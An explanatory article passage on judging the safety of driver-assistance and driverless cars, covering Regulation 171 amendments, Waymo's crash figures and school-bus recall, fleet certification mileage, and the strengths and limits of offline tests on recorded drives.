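Changes to the rules for supervised systems may make it harder to separate the driver's contribution from the system's. In 2026 a UN working group backed amendments to Regulation 171 that allow more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres started by the car. According to the meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative worried that this might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. A driver with both hands on the wheel can correct a small error almost without noticing, while a hands-off driver either lets it pass or takes over completely, so takeover rates from the two arrangements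 would not be comparable.

### Services without a driver

When a company removes the safety driver, there are no takeovers to count. Remote staff may still advise a stuck car, and California now sets standards for them, but they usually can't catch a steering error within a second. Regulators and the public judge these services mainly on crashes.

Waymo has the largest record. For its first 127 million driverless miles, to September 2025, it reported 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 80 per cent fewer crashes with any injury. These figures are more direct evidence of safety than any takeover rate or steering error could be, because they measure harm itself.

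Critics question the comparison. Waymo's own researchers chose the human benchmark, and they had to estimate how many minor human crashes are never reported to the police. The benchmark includes old cars and drunk drivers, so a sober person in a new car would be harder to beat. Deaths are still too rare to compare with confidence. These objections mainly affect the exact percentages. Even fairly large errors in the benchmark would not eliminate a gap as large as 91 per cent, though the gap might not hold on new kinds of road.

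Self-driving cars with a low crash rate can also repeatedly make a specific dangerous error. Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, and the company recalled its software in December 2025. This pattern had not shown up in the crash figures. Authorities therefore need reports of traffic violations as well as crash figures. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue notices of such violations to the manufacturer.

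The bigger difficulty for certification is that crash rates only become available once the cars are in service. Manually driven Teslas in North America have a major collision about once per 2 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it has a lower rate, a driverless service would have to drive about 6 million miles without a major collision, over a hundred times California's minimum for each test phase. A regulator can deal with this by letting a fleet grow in steps and checking the crash record before each step. The California DMV can now limit the size of a fleet and where, how fast and in what weather it drives.

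### The case for tests on recordings

The best argument for offline tests is that developers can rerun them in full after every update. Driving software may change every few weeks, and European authorities have to check each update to an approved assistance system before owners get it, as TechCentral.ie notes. The original Dutch approval took 18 months, and no authority can repeat that process for every version. Kilometres driven with the old network are also doubtful evidence about a retrained one.

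A library of recordings also gives both versions the same images, so weather and driver mood cannot explain a difference between them. The library can include near-crashes that nobody would restage with a real car. An assessor can look at individual scenes and may notice that a version with a better average has become much worse in tunnels.

Testers can rerun both recordings and simulations, but a simulator adds errors that a network may learn to exploit, whereas the images in a recording are real. Recordings are therefore among the best ways to check how a network interprets a real scene.

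Steering-error counts on recorded drives cannot show that an update is safe. If retraining has damaged a model's ability to return to its lane, its score on recordings may stay the same or even improve, so an unchanged score is no reason to skip the driving tests. The score also becomes less informative over time, because a developer who checks every version against the same recordings will gradually fit the model to them.

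Offline tests would be well suited to one decision under Regulation 171. When a manufacturer changes an approved system, the authority has to judge whether the change is harmless or requires further tests. If the new version steers differently from the old one on a few hundred of the library's bends, the authority can test the car on those bends. If the two versions steer almost identically everywhere, it could settle for fewer driving tests, as long as these include starting the car off-centre and checking that it returns to the centre.
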